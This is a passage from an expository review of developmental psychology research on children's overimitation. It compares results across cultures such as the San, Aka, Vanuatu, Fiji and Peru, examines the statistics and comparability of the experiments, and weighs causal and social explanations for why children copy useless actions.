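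A similar proportion of children in each group copied irrelevant actions at least some of the time, but the German children who did so were more persistent from one task to the next. The researchers concluded that culture may influence how much children overimitate rather than whether they do it.

A hypothetical example shows how this distinction can matter. Suppose that twenty children in each of two towns try five tasks, and that twelve in each town copy a useless action at least once. Those twelve copy on four tasks each in the first town and on two each in the second. The average across all twenty children is then 2.4 tasks in the first town and 1.2 in the second. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that half as many children overimitate in the second town, although the number is twelve in both.

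The Namibian result is stronger evidence against the claim that children overimitate to the same extent everywhere than against the claim that children everywhere overimitate. It also differs from the Aka result. Berl and Hewlett counted children as imitating if they copied even one action, and far fewer Aka children than comparison children did so. The Aka and Namibian results may differ because the six-step sequence in the Aka study was harder to remember than the simpler Namibian tasks, or because the two populations really differ.

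Overimitation also varies among former hunter-gatherer groups, so having parents or grandparents who lived by foraging does not by itself predict what a child will do with a puzzle box. The San children in the previous section's experiments copied the irrelevant action on almost all of the boxes, whereas the Hai||om children copied less persistently than German children. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* describes the results from foraging societies as "more mixed" than those from Western ones.

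### Children who copy more than Western children

Some children outside the West copy more than Western children do, which suggests that Western upbringing is not the main cause of overimitation. *A cross-cultural comparison of children's imitative flexibility* compared 142 children aged 6 to 8 in the United States and Vanuatu, where families in the study lived largely by subsistence. The task had a practical purpose in some cases and was a convention in others.

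Children in both Vanuatu and the United States copied more faithfully when the task was conventional. On the practical tasks, where a child might reasonably look for a shortcut, children in Vanuatu copied more faithfully than American children. One proposed reason is that adults in Vanuatu raise children to conform. The experiment measured how closely children followed a demonstration, a broader measure than whether they copied a visibly useless step. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that close copying comes mainly from Western parenting.

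Fong and colleagues found that children aged 4 to 6 from a rural indigenous community in Malaysia copied a demonstration on a puzzle box more faithfully than children in Malaysian towns or urban Australia (cited in Barbarroja, Ordin and colleagues, 2023, *Imitation fidelity increases with age in boys, but not in girls*).

Some non-Western groups copied less faithfully than Western groups and others copied more faithfully, which strengthens the case for cultural variation. Confusion over unfamiliar plastic boxes could explain the lower scores, but it is harder to see how it would make children in rural Malaysia copy more faithfully than children in Australia. The categories "Western" and "non-Western" are too broad to explain this pattern. The findings suggest that researchers should instead compare specific practices, such as how much adults value obedience or how often children face tools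 they don't understand.

### Different courses of development in Fiji and Peru

Researchers have tended to assume that overimitation increases through childhood and stays high in adults. The Aka seemed to follow this pattern with a delay, but *Irrelevant-action imitation is short-term and contextual* (2020) describes a community that did not follow it.

The researchers recruited 44 adults and 42 children in Yasawa, Fiji, and 48 adults and 47 children in Huatasani, Peru. The adults averaged about 40 years old in Yasawa and 38 in Huatasani, and the children averaged between 9 and 10 in both places. Participants watched a video demonstration of a puzzle box, tried the box themselves, and tried it again a month later. The researchers traced how copying changed across the whole range of ages, rather than only comparing children with adults.

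In Yasawa, copying of irrelevant actions increased with age throughout childhood and levelled off in adulthood, a pattern familiar from Western studies. In Huatasani, the trend curved, and adults copied fewer irrelevant actions than any other age group at either site.

Aka adults copied much more than Aka children, whereas adults in Huatasani copied less than any other age group, so the two groups depart from the Western pattern in opposite ways. Later development along the Western course might explain the Aka result, but it cannot explain the Huatasani result. The Huatasani result is therefore stronger evidence against a common course of development than the Aka result alone, and it comes from larger samples.

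This result does not show that adults in Huatasani never overimitate. They were tested with only one kind of box and a video demonstration, and people often copy less from a video than from someone in the room. Taking local circumstances into account, the researchers concluded that copying depends on the social context of the demonstration. Adults in Huatasani might copy much more from a respected neighbour showing them how to prepare for a festival. But the video format alone cannot explain the contrast between the two communities, because both saw the same video.

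### What remains after a month

The second test in Fiji and Peru examined whether overimitation lasts, which most experiments leave out. A child who taps a box a minute after an adult does may not tap it a month later, and a tradition can survive only if people continue the actions or see them again.

After a month, people of all ages in both communities performed fewer irrelevant actions, but they copied no fewer useful ones and were no less successful at reaching the goal. The researchers inferred that copying irrelevant actions has a short-term function. It may help people explore an unfamiliar object, for instance, or get on with the person demonstrating it.

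The decline may also be due to ordinary forgetting. After a month, seeing the door could still remind people to open it, but nothing about the box would remind them to tap it. People had also opened the box once already, so they had a chance to learn which steps mattered. But San children with this kind of experience still copied when they watched a fresh demonstration, so experience may not be enough to explain the decline.

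The result is only limited evidence against the idea that people store useless actions as lasting conventions, because communities seldom teach a convention in a single session and then go a month without reinforcing it. A child sees table manners at every meal and is often corrected. The participants in Fiji and Peru had only the original demonstration to learn from.

These two communities differed in how copying changed with age, but in both the irrelevant actions faded over time. Two communities are too few to establish that this decline is universal. The German children's persistence in the Namibian study is a separate matter because it involved repeated copying across tasks, not memory after a month.

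### Boys and girls

Comparisons between cultures can hide large differences within each culture. Frick and colleagues tested 208 children aged 5 to 12 in a French city and in a rural town and village in Serbia. Each child had a minute to get a small bucket containing a reward out of a tall glass jar, and could use a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string. The solution was to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook, which only 67 children managed unaided.

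The other 141 then watched an adult. For 61 of them, the adult only bent the pipe cleaner. For the other 80, the adult first laid the string in a circle around the jar, which did nothing, and then bent the pipe cleaner. The researchers counted children as overimitators if they made a full circle with the string before picking up the pipe cleaner. Only one of the 61 children who had not seen the adult use the string touched it, so children who circled the jar had almost certainly copied the adult.

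| Country | Boys who copied | Girls who copied |
|---|---|---|
| France | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Serbia | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

*Children who copied the irrelevant string action, from Frick and colleagues.*

The two countries hardly differed overall, with 28 percent of the French children and 27 percent of the Serbian children copying the string. The gap between the sexes was much larger, at 45 percent of boys and 12 percent of girls. A tendency to copy adults of their own sex would not explain this gap, because a man tested the French children and women tested the Serbian ones. Frick and colleagues suggest that boys pay more attention to objects that might serve as tools, and so were more likely to pick up the string.

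However, they had not predicted the difference, and their review of earlier work found no study that clearly reported one. The task was also unusual, because it used separate objects for the useful and useless actions, and only children who had failed to solve the problem saw a demonstration. Berl and Hewlett found no difference between the sexes in any of their groups.

Barbarroja and colleagues found a different pattern among 87 children aged 3 to 6 in Catalonia. Their apparatus had one useless hole and one useful one, as in Horner and Whiten's experiment, and they scored each child from 0 to 7 on how closely they matched the demonstration. Boys' scores increased with age, while girls' scores did not. The researchers think girls may reach a high level of copying earlier, which would mean young girls copy more than young boys.

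The older boys may also have scored higher partly because more of them could do the task at all. A child who never put the stick into either hole scored zero, and 7 of the 22 younger boys failed to get the reward from the opaque apparatus, compared with 1 of the 22 older boys.

These studies show that the mix of boys and girls in a sample can affect a comparison between cultures, though they do not establish that either sex generally overimitates more. In the study in Fiji and Peru, boys were 38 percent of the children in Yasawa and 72 percent of those in Huatasani. If boys and girls respond differently to a particular box, some of the apparent difference between two communities could come from the different proportions of boys in their samples.

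## Whether the experiments are comparable across cultures

San children copied a useless action on almost every box, while most of the Aka children who got the gum copied no useless actions. Researchers who consider overimitation universal rely on the San result, and those who consider it cultural rely on the Aka result. Both infer children's tendency to overimitate from their scores on a box, which is safe only if the experiments measured the same behaviour equally well in every place. Otherwise, the scores can hide real differences between children or show differences that don't exist.

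### The comparison of San and Brisbane children

The claim that San and Western children overimitate equally began with the first experiment in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, in which sixteen children watched a demonstration. The eight San children copied the irrelevant action on 23 of 24 boxes, and the eight Brisbane children copied it on 20 of 24.

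The published statistics fit only one set of individual scores. Seven San children copied on all three boxes and one copied on two. In Brisbane, five children copied on all three boxes, two copied on two boxes, and one copied on a single box. If that last child had copied on all three, the gap between the group totals would have shrunk from three boxes to one.

Nielsen and Tomaselli compared the groups with a t-test. This test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically strays from the true one by chance. They obtained a t of 1.27, and with groups of this size a difference is significant only if t exceeds about 2.14. Working backwards, the standard error is 0.38 / 1.27, or about 0.30 boxes. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, extends 2.14 standard errors on either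 side of the observed difference:

0.38 ± (2.14 × 0.30) ≈ −0.26 to 1.0 boxes

The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, so San and Brisbane children may be equally inclined to copy. But the interval also includes a true difference of almost a whole box out of three. To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then obtain an interval that lies entirely within that limit. This interval would not fit within a limit of even half a box. Narrowing it to a quarter of a box on either side would take more than 40 children in each place.

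An experiment this small would also miss many real differences. If the true gap were half a box, only about one in three such experiments would give a significant result.

The interval is more useful for testing Nielsen and Tomaselli's prediction that San children would copy less, because a shortfall of more than a quarter of a box fits the data poorly. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that San children do not copy much less on these boxes, but weak evidence that they copy equally. The interval is approximate, because the formula works best when scores can vary freely in both directions, and 12 of the 16 children had the highest possible score.

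The same caution applies to the non-significant difference between Aka and Ngandu children in the number of useless actions. Berl and Hewlett's 95 percent interval runs from 0.8 fewer actions by Ngandu children to 2.7 more.

### Different boxes, demonstrators and scores

Comparisons between studies are harder still, because the procedures differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Apparatus | Live demonstrations | Demonstrator | What the researchers scored |
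|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Tomaselli, San and Brisbane | Three opaque boxes | 3 | Experimenter | Number of boxes on which the child copied the irrelevant action |
| Nielsen and Tomaselli, Platfontein | Three opaque boxes | 3 | Community member or visitor | Same |
| Nielsen and colleagues, San and Australian | Two lidded boxes joined by a dowel | 2 | Experimenter | Number of taps and toys |
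| Berl and Hewlett, Aka and Ngandu | Transparent box with an opaque reward chamber | 3 | Local man | Number, share and order of actions, and whether the child copied any useless one |
| Frick and colleagues, French and Serbian | Transparent jar | 1 | Adult native speaker | Whether the child circled the jar with string |

*Procedures in five comparisons of overimitation.*

The study in Fiji and Peru differed again, since participants there watched a video.

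The choice of task can affect results more than the choice of population. Only 28 percent of the French children circled the jar with string, while 40 percent of the Aka children who got the gum copied at least one useless action. These figures don't show that French children overimitate less than Aka children, because the French children saw one demonstration instead of three and used separate objects for the useful and useless actions. Frick and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of overimitation studies had used Horner and Whiten's design, in which one stick performs both kinds of action. They suggested that this design may increase copying by drawing attention to the stick.

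The San boxes were opaque and the Aka box was transparent, which could partly explain the different results. But the San children who had already opened all three boxes by hand still copied everything. Differences in memory demands could also explain the results, because the San children had to remember one irrelevant action per box and the Aka children had to remember four in a row. However, an Aka child who copied just one of the four still counted as an imitator.

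The scoring rules also complicate the comparison between Aka and British children. Berl and Hewlett took the British figures from earlier studies, which had classified each child by their main approach, but used a more lenient rule for counting Aka children as imitators. This difference cannot have created the gap between Aka children and British three- and five-year-olds, none of whom emulated, but it makes the resemblance between Aka children and British toddlers less certain. Some toddlers who mainly emulated may have copied a useless action or two, which would have made them imitators under Berl and Hewlett's rule.

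In the Aka study, the best evidence that Aka and Ngandu children differ is the share who got the gum without copying any useless action. The two groups also differed in the share of insertions that went into the useless hole, but people who had watched a demonstration did not score detectably higher on this measure than people who had not, so it may partly reflect how children explore a box. Watching did make people follow the demonstrated order much more closely, but the two groups of children did not differ significantly on that measure.

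### How a procedure can create a false difference

An experiment that suits one population better than another can make the two look different. Marin and colleagues note that researchers seldom describe how the demonstrator and the child got to know each other before the test, although playing together briefly may make the demonstrator seem more worth copying.

Some children are also more used to the experimental situation. Stengelin (2026), in *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development*, points out that children in the usual Western samples often deal with unfamiliar adults one-on-one and relax after a short warm-up. They are comfortable with video instructions and with devices whose workings they cannot see. Elsewhere, the same procedure may make children hesitant, and a child who hardly touches the box will copy little.

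The Aka children showed some signs of hesitancy. Only four of the nine who received the box without a demonstration engaged with it, and many Aka children had declined to take part when the demonstrator was Ngandu. But hesitancy does not easily explain the main result, because the Aka children who emulated were not too shy to open the door and take the gum.

What adults say during a test can also affect children's scores. Marin and colleagues report that some researchers answer children's questions with "do it however you want" and others with something like "go on, just give it a try". The first answer gives a child clearer permission to leave steps out. Children also comment on the task, and some try to correct the demonstrator, but researchers seldom report their own responses. If experimenters in one country gave more permissive answers than those in another, the children's scores could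 differ for that reason alone.

Using the same wording everywhere would not make the experiments fully comparable. In *Watch me*, Bach and Pauen (2026) found that telling preschoolers how something should be done affected their overimitation in the laboratory but not at home. The same instruction may therefore affect overimitation differently in a Brisbane office than beside a dwelling in the Kalahari.

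How much children copy also depends on who the demonstrator is. Stengelin, Ball and colleagues reported this result for 72 German children in *Children over-imitate adults and peers more than puppets*. Experiments usually use an unfamiliar adult, but Marin and colleagues observe that in many communities children learn largely from siblings, grandparents and other relatives. A child who seldom learns from strangers might copy a stranger less than children elsewhere do, but copy an older sister just as much.

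Rewards also make the experiments harder to compare, because a piece of gum or a small toy may matter much more to one child than to another. A child who badly wants the gum might go straight for it, or might copy every step for fear of failing. Marin and colleagues add that researchers do not always tell children whether they may keep the reward. It is therefore hard to predict which way rewards bias the results, but the direction could easily differ between a city with plenty of toys and a forest camp with few.

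The most far-reaching objection is that in almost every experiment, the child can see when they have succeeded, usually because they are holding a reward. Marin and colleagues contrast this with rituals, whose purpose may be invisible. Nahua children in Mexico, for example, help to prepare bread for the Day of the Dead as an offering to welcome the spirits of ancestors. A community might teach its children to be efficient with tools and exact in ceremonies, and a puzzle box with gum inside would measure only the efficiency.

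The study of children in Vanuatu and the United States shows the danger of comparing cultures with only one version of a task. Researchers would have reported a cultural difference in copying if they had used only the practical version, and little difference if they had used only the conventional one, on which Hoehl and colleagues report high rates in both groups.

### How a procedure can create a false similarity

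Yes-or-no scoring, which ignores repetition and order, has the opposite effect. All sixteen children in the San and Brisbane samples copied the irrelevant action on at least one box, so scoring each child yes or no would have given 100 percent in both places and hidden the difference between 23 boxes and 20.

Marin and colleagues object that the details missed by yes-or-no scoring are often the ones that matter to people in a culture. In Japan, the depth of a bow depends on the occasion and the person receiving it. Some forms of prayer require a fixed number of repetitions, or purification beforehand. Yes-or-no scoring would give the same result for two groups of children who both tapped a box, even if only one group took care to tap it three times, on the correct side and at the right moment.

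This disagreement is partly about definition. Marin and colleagues define overimitation as near-identical reproduction of a whole action sequence, whereas Hoehl and colleagues define it as copying visibly unnecessary actions. A child who taps once after seeing three unnecessary taps has overimitated under the second definition but arguably not under the first. Researchers could therefore agree on what children in two countries did but disagree on whether both groups overimitated.

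Scores also look similar when most children reach the maximum, and social pressure can push them there. Stengelin cites a 2019 experiment with children from a German city and two rural Namibian populations, the Hai||om and the Ovambo. All three groups overimitated more when they were observed. The adult stayed with the child in both the San and the Aka experiments, so an observer's presence does not explain why their results differ. But it may have pushed both the San and the Brisbane scores towards the maximum.

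An opaque box can hide a difference between groups. Two groups may copy equally when they can't see the mechanism, even if only one of them would keep copying after looking inside.

Marin and colleagues do not estimate the size of any of these effects. They give good reasons to doubt small differences and apparent equality between cultures, but they don't show that any particular result is wrong. A more direct test would give San, Aka and Western children the same transparent boxes, with demonstrators from their own communities, and would score the number and order of actions as well as whether each one occurred. It would also include a task without a reward.

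### Two readings of the same research

Stengelin writes that children in subsistence communities with little emphasis on formal schooling are "considerably less prone to over-imitate". Hoehl and colleagues observed that every cross-cultural study had found some overimitation. The two statements are compatible, because overimitation can be universal even if children in some communities copy less than children in others.

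Stengelin's statement describes the Aka children well, but it is too broad for subsistence communities in general. Ngandu children, whose families grow their own food, did not differ significantly from British children of similar age. The statement also fits poorly with the results from Vanuatu and with the 2020 comparison of Hai||om and German children, which Stengelin does not cite. That comparison found a difference only in persistence.

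The San results fit the statement least well, because the confidence interval is hard to reconcile with San children copying much less than Brisbane children. Stengelin could fairly reply that the San children had access to schools and so do not belong in the category, but the claim would then rest on very few populations.

Some universalist summaries also overstate the evidence. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* says that San and Aboriginal children overimitated "at the same frequency" as Brisbane children, which treats the lack of a significant difference as proof of equality. It also says that all the participants in the Aka study were more likely than not to perform the irrelevant actions, which is hard to reconcile with the 60 percent of successful Aka children who copied none.

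Children in most of the populations tested often copy useless actions, and the Aka result is too large to dismiss as an artifact of scoring. But the experiments differ too much to support a ranking of cultures by how much their children overimitate.

### Automatic imitation in 22 nations

*Little evidence for cultural differences in automatic imitation* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger, standardised study of another kind of copying. It analysed results from 4,447 adults in 22 nations, including Indonesia, Turkey, Colombia and the United States. All of them did the same online task with instructions in a national language.

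Participants held down two keys with the index and middle fingers of the right hand. They lifted the index finger when the number 1 appeared on the screen and the middle finger when 2 appeared. At the same moment, a hand on the screen lifted either the same finger or the other one. People tend to respond faster when the fingers match, which suggests that seeing a movement prepares them to make it. The hand wore a blue glove to hide its skin colour.

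A matching finger can also help because it moves on the same side of the screen. The researchers therefore showed the hand in two orientations to separate the effect of position from the effect of seeing the same finger move. Matching fingers sped up responses by about 6 milliseconds when the positions conflicted and about 10 when they agreed. When the positions agreed, the effect appeared in all 22 nations.

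Genschow and colleagues predicted more imitation in collectivist nations, where people are thought to pay more attention to others, but found no convincing support for this. In trials where the positions conflicted, the data were only 1.77 times as likely if collectivism made no difference as if it did, which is close to no evidence either way. When the positions agreed, imitation was slightly stronger in individualist nations, though the researchers regard this result as preliminary. Even with thousands of participants, they concluded only that a strong cultural influence is unlikely and that a weaker one remains possible.

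We can learn little about overimitation from their result. A person in the finger task responds within about half a second and is trying to follow the number, so they have to overcome a tendency to copy the hand. A child at a puzzle box has time to choose, and performs a whole extra action on purpose. Someone could be slightly slower to lift a finger when another hand lifts a different one, and still ignore every useless step on a box. Genschow and colleagues also cite recordings from monkeys as evidence that seeing and performing an action share the same motor plans, but researchers have not found overimitation even in apes.

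The samples differ as well. Genschow and colleagues recruited adults through an online survey company, so their participants had computers and were used to following instructions on a screen. A study that recruits this way can cover 22 nations and still have no participants who live as the Aka do.

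## Mistaken causes and social ties as explanations

Children may copy useless actions because they misunderstand how an object works. For example, after seeing an adult tap the lid of a box, they may conclude that the tap is needed to open it. Or they may copy the tap to please the adult or to be like them, regardless of what they think it does to the box. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have varied who is in the room, how much of the mechanism the child can see, and what the child already knows about opening the box.

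### Copying as a mistake about causes

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued that when children watch an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object, they automatically encode each deliberate action as necessary for the object to work. They called this automatic causal encoding. It would usually serve children well, as would a rule of thumb to copy deliberate actions. If the process is automatic, children should keep copying even when they have good reason to stop.

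The researchers first trained 63 children aged 3 to 5 to tell necessary actions from useless ones. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight see-through household containers, usually adding a useless step. For example, he tapped the side of a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked each child which actions he "had to do" and which were silly, praised correct answers and corrected most of the wrong ones. Immediately afterwards, he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again mixing useful and useless actions. He then told the child to get the turtle out in any way they liked, and left the room.

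The three objects were a box with a bolt, a cage with a basket that turned, and a dome. Children often copied the useless action on all of them. Another 62 children had the same training but never saw the experimenter open the objects, and few of them touched the useless parts. Compared with this group, children who saw a demonstration had 147 times the odds of using the useless part on the box, 22 times on the cage and 5 times on the dome. Children who were best at spotting silly actions during training copied as often as the others.

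The experimenter then told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. An assistant brought the objects back in, supposedly for the next child. The experimenter, who seemed to be in a hurry, asked the child to check whether the assistant had remembered to put the turtles back. When left alone with the objects, children operated the useless parts of the cage and the dome about as often as before. They used the bolt on the box less often, but still four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

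In a stricter test with 29 new children, the experimenter warned them that he might do something "silly and extra", like tapping with the feather, and told them to do only what they had to. Copying did not fall significantly, and Lyons and his co-authors concluded that children are largely unable to avoid it. That conclusion is too strong for the data. The 29 children were split between two objects, and for the box the published statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.10, so the warning may have had a moderate effect that the test was too small to detect.

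The same 29 children also provided the best evidence that beliefs about causes play a part. They watched the experimenter perform a useless action on one half of an object and a useful action on the other half. A connector joined the halves for some children, and a gap separated them for others. Children copied the useless action much more often when the halves were joined. With a gap, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even young infants expect that one object cannot move another without touching it, so a child could not easily believe that an action on a separate object helped to release the turtle. If children copied purely to join in, the gap should not have affected how often they copied.

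Children also adapted how they performed the useless actions. Some saw the experimenter turn the basket in the cage by an awkward handle near its centre. Of those who copied the turn, 78 percent used an easier grip. They seem to have concluded that they had to turn the basket, but not that they had to do it the experimenter's way.

### Weighing the evidence of a demonstration

Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, also explain copying by what children believe about causes. In their account, however, children weigh the evidence, and how much they copy depends on what the demonstrator seems to know. They express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

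p(h | a, e) ∝ p(e | h, a) × p(a | h) × p(h)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about which actions work, *a* is the sequence of actions the demonstrator performs, and *e* is what happens next. p(h) is how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and p(e | h, a) is the chance that those actions would lead to that result if the hypothesis is true. p(a | h) is the chance that this demonstrator would choose those actions if the hypothesis is true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner calculates the product for each hypothesis and then scales the products to add up to 1.

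In an invented example, a girl sees someone tap a toy and then twist it, and the toy plays music. She starts by giving a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the toy needs both actions and 0.5 to the hypothesis that the twist alone is enough. The toy was certain to play music under either hypothesis, so she cannot tell from the result alone which is right.

Suppose first that the demonstrator has never seen the toy before and is equally likely to try "tap, twist" or "twist". The chance of seeing "tap, twist" is then 0.5 under both hypotheses. The girl has learned nothing about the tap, so the probability that it is needed stays at 0.5.

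Now suppose that the demonstrator is a teacher who knows how the toy works and shows only sequences that play music. If the toy needs both actions, the teacher has to show "tap, twist", so the chance of seeing it is 1. If the twist is enough, the teacher could show either sequence. Buchsbaum and her colleagues assume that a teacher chooses each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would make the learner believe the truth. "Twist" alone would make the girl certain, while "tap, twist" would leave her at 0.5, so the chance that the teacher shows "tap, twist" is 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one third. The probability that the toy needs the tap is now:

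(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

The girl saw the same actions and heard the same music, but the probability that the tap was useful rose from 0.5 to 0.75 because a teacher who knew it was useless would probably have left it out. If she also assumes that the teacher anticipated this reasoning, the probability rises to 0.83.

Buchsbaum and her colleagues tested the idea with children of about four and a half and a toy that seemed to play music after certain sequences of three actions, though the experimenter actually set off the music by remote control. In the first experiment, she told 81 children that she did not know how the toy worked, then tried five sequences. For some children, the same three actions came before the music every time. For others, the first action varied but the last two were always the same when music played. For the rest, music played no matter which actions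 came before the last one. In the second experiment, 27 children saw the sequences in which only the last two actions were constant, but the experimenter said she knew how the toy worked and would show them.

| Demonstrator | What always came before the music | Copied all three actions | Last two only | Last one only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The same three actions | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
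| Naive | The same last two actions | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Naive | The same last action | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Teacher | The same last two actions | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

*Number of children, out of 27 in each row, from Buchsbaum and colleagues.*

Some children worked out shorter sequences that they had never seen anyone perform without extra actions, which they would not have done if they automatically treated every deliberate action as necessary. Seven children found a two-action short cut with the naive demonstrator, but none used it when the experimenter presented herself as a teacher. The number who copied all three actions rose only from 10 to 14, so the main evidence for the teacher's influence is that no child used the short cut.

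This copying is not strictly overimitation, because the toy's mechanism was hidden. The model also does not easily explain why the children trained by Lyons and his co-authors copied the experimenter. They had just watched him do one silly thing after another, which should have taught them that his actions were a poor guide to which actions were necessary.

### Copying to belong

Over and Carpenter (2013), in *The Social Side of Imitation*, start from people's need to belong to a group. They argue that what children copy depends on what they want at the time. Children who want to learn a skill tend to copy the steps that work, while those who want to get on with someone tend to copy that person closely, because this shows that they are alike. Children can also want both, as when they learn how their group does things.

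Social pressure also matters. Adults may tease or correct a child who does something the wrong way, and children can feel pressure even when nobody has said anything. Over and Carpenter describe an experiment in which four-year-olds heard other children give an obviously wrong answer. The four-year-olds gave the same answer in about 40 percent of trials when they had to answer in public, but almost never when they could answer in private. In another experiment, children copied an adult more closely after watching a cartoon in which a group of shapes left one shape out, perhaps because the cartoon had made them keener to fit in.

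Unlike automatic encoding, this account explains why the same child may copy closely on one occasion and selectively on another. But researchers can easily credit a child with a social goal after the child copies and a learning goal after the child does not. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, point out that it is unclear how children come to adopt one goal or the other. To test the account fairly, researchers therefore have to create the social motive first and then see whether copying changes.

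| Situation | Automatic causal encoding | Weighing evidence about causes | Affiliation and social pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator leaves | No change | No change | Less copying |
| The mechanism is visible | Little change, unless the action clearly cannot affect the reward | Less copying | Little change |
| The child knows a shorter way | Less copying, if the mistaken belief gives way | Little or no copying | Copying continues if the child wants to please or resemble the demonstrator |

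*What each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.*

### When the demonstrator leaves

In a 2019 experiment, 125 Hai||om, Ovambo and German children aged 3 to 8 copied more when the demonstrator was present, as the social explanation predicts. If children copied only because they misunderstood the object, the demonstrator's presence would make no difference. The experiment is the best evidence that social motives affect copying well beyond Western cities.

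The same experiment also gave a reason for caution about the affiliation account. On a separate measure, children who more readily tried to draw the adult back into a shared activity did not copy more. The adult's presence may therefore affect copying for some reason other than a wish for company, such as a sense that the adult expects a certain performance. *Young children use imitation to communicate* adds that closer copying in front of a demonstrator does not show that children mean to send a message. Showing that requires evidence that children try to make sure others see them copy, and Over and Carpenter cite an experiment in which five-year-olds did so.

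Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2018), in *Are you watching me?*, found a more complicated pattern among 86 English children aged 4 to 11. An experimenter opened four simple transparent boxes, adding a useless action each time, and asked the children to get the toys out as quickly as they could. She then watched, left the room, or stayed in her seat and turned her back. Children copied the useless action on an average of 2.77 of the four boxes both when she watched and when she left, but on only 1.83 when she turned her back.

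Marsh and her colleagues suggest that children may assume an adult who has left can somehow still see them, but recognize that an adult with her back turned can't. Alternatively, children may lose interest in copying an adult who turns away without explanation because she seems uninterested. Both explanations are social, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. But a causal account would have to explain why a child's beliefs about a box depend on which way an adult is facing.

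Studies of whether children still overimitate when left alone have produced conflicting results. The children tested by Lyons and his co-authors kept copying after the study had supposedly ended. Hoehl and colleagues report that in a similar later study by McGuigan and Robertson, with children of about the same age, most overimitated during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once it was officially over. Adults and children at Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger who had already walked off, which Whiten and colleagues argue social theories cannot readily explain. They prefer the idea that people copy everything at first and drop useless steps later.

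The four-year-olds who went along with a wrong answer rarely did so when they could answer in private. Children often overimitate even when nobody is watching, so overimitation can't be mere compliance with an observer. Over and Carpenter could reply that children still feel social pressure when they are alone, but then observing children alone would no longer test their account.

### When the mechanism is visible

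The children in Horner and Whiten's study copied as much on the transparent box as on the opaque one, as automatic encoding would predict, but they had seen only one way to open the box. Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues (2018), in *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'*, gave 165 children aged 4 to 7 the same two boxes but had two adults demonstrate. One adult performed only the useful steps, and the other added useless ones. Neither took out the prize, so the demonstrations did not show whether either method worked. For about half the children, the experimenter had first taught the inefficient adult how to open the box, behind a screen that hid the box but not the people.

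Children aged 6 and 7 copied far more useless actions on the opaque box than on the transparent one. When neither adult had been taught, they averaged 2.3 on the opaque box and 0.5 on the transparent one, on a scale from 0 to 6. When the inefficient adult had been taught, the averages were slightly higher, at 3.21 and 1.13, but neither increase was significant. Children aged 4 and 5 did not differ significantly between conditions. The older children's results fit the idea that learners weigh evidence, since they mostly ignored the longer method when they could see inside the box and had watched someone do without it, but relied on it more when they couldn't see inside.

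Uncertainty about an object also seems to increase copying when nothing is hidden. Marsh and her colleagues added buttons, switches or decorations with no function to some of their transparent boxes. On average, children copied the useless action on 1.31 of the two altered boxes and 1.13 of the two plain ones. They were also slightly worse at telling useful from useless actions on the altered boxes. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) reports more copying when the demonstrator uses one tool for both useful and useless actions, and when children have already failed at the task. In both cases, a child has more reason to suspect that a puzzling step matters.

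Yet children also copy actions they consider silly. In a 2014 experiment, Marsh and her colleagues asked 94 children aged 5 to 8 to do five simple tasks with familiar objects, such as building a tower of blocks or taking a toy duck out of a box. The demonstrator added a useless action to each task, such as tapping the lid twice. Although the experimenter asked the children to be quick, 62 percent copied at least one useless action. They copied an average of 2.9 of the five after a live demonstration and 1.2 after a video.

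Afterwards the children rated individual actions on a scale from 1 (very sensible) to 5 (very silly). On average, they rated useless actions 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than useful ones, depending on the task. Children who had copied a useless action drew a slightly sharper distinction than those who had not, but the difference was only just significant. Children can therefore overimitate without mistaken beliefs about causes. Because they gave the ratings after their turns, some may have realised that an action was pointless only by doing it, but this seems unlikely for actions like tapping a lid or turning a block.

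This does not refute Lyons and his co-authors, who proposed automatic encoding for unfamiliar objects. The children they trained could easily say that tapping a jar with a feather was silly, but they were asked only to judge the tapping, so nobody knows whether they would have copied it. Marsh and her colleagues suggest that mistaken beliefs may matter more before the age of five and social motives more afterwards. The rise in copying with age would fit this suggestion, since older children in their study responded more strongly to a live demonstrator.

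### When the child knows a shorter way

A child who has seen that the shorter way works has no causal reason to add steps, but San children who had opened every box by hand still copied the longer method. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and Blank that gives a social reason for such copying. Children watched two adults open a container, one with useless actions and one without. Then one adult left, and the other handed over the container. Children tended to copy the useless actions if the adult who had performed them stayed, and to omit them if that adult left. All the children had the same information about the container, so the difference must come from which adult stayed.

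In a 2014 experiment that Hoehl and colleagues also review, five-year-olds were alone when they took their turns. They copied useless actions after a first demonstration, then largely dropped them when a second adult showed them the efficient method in a friendly, communicative way. If the second adult ignored the children while demonstrating, they kept the useless actions, even though the efficient method was equally visible. A mistaken belief that those actions were necessary would have to be very resistant to evidence to survive that demonstration, and it is unclear why it should depend on the adult's manner.

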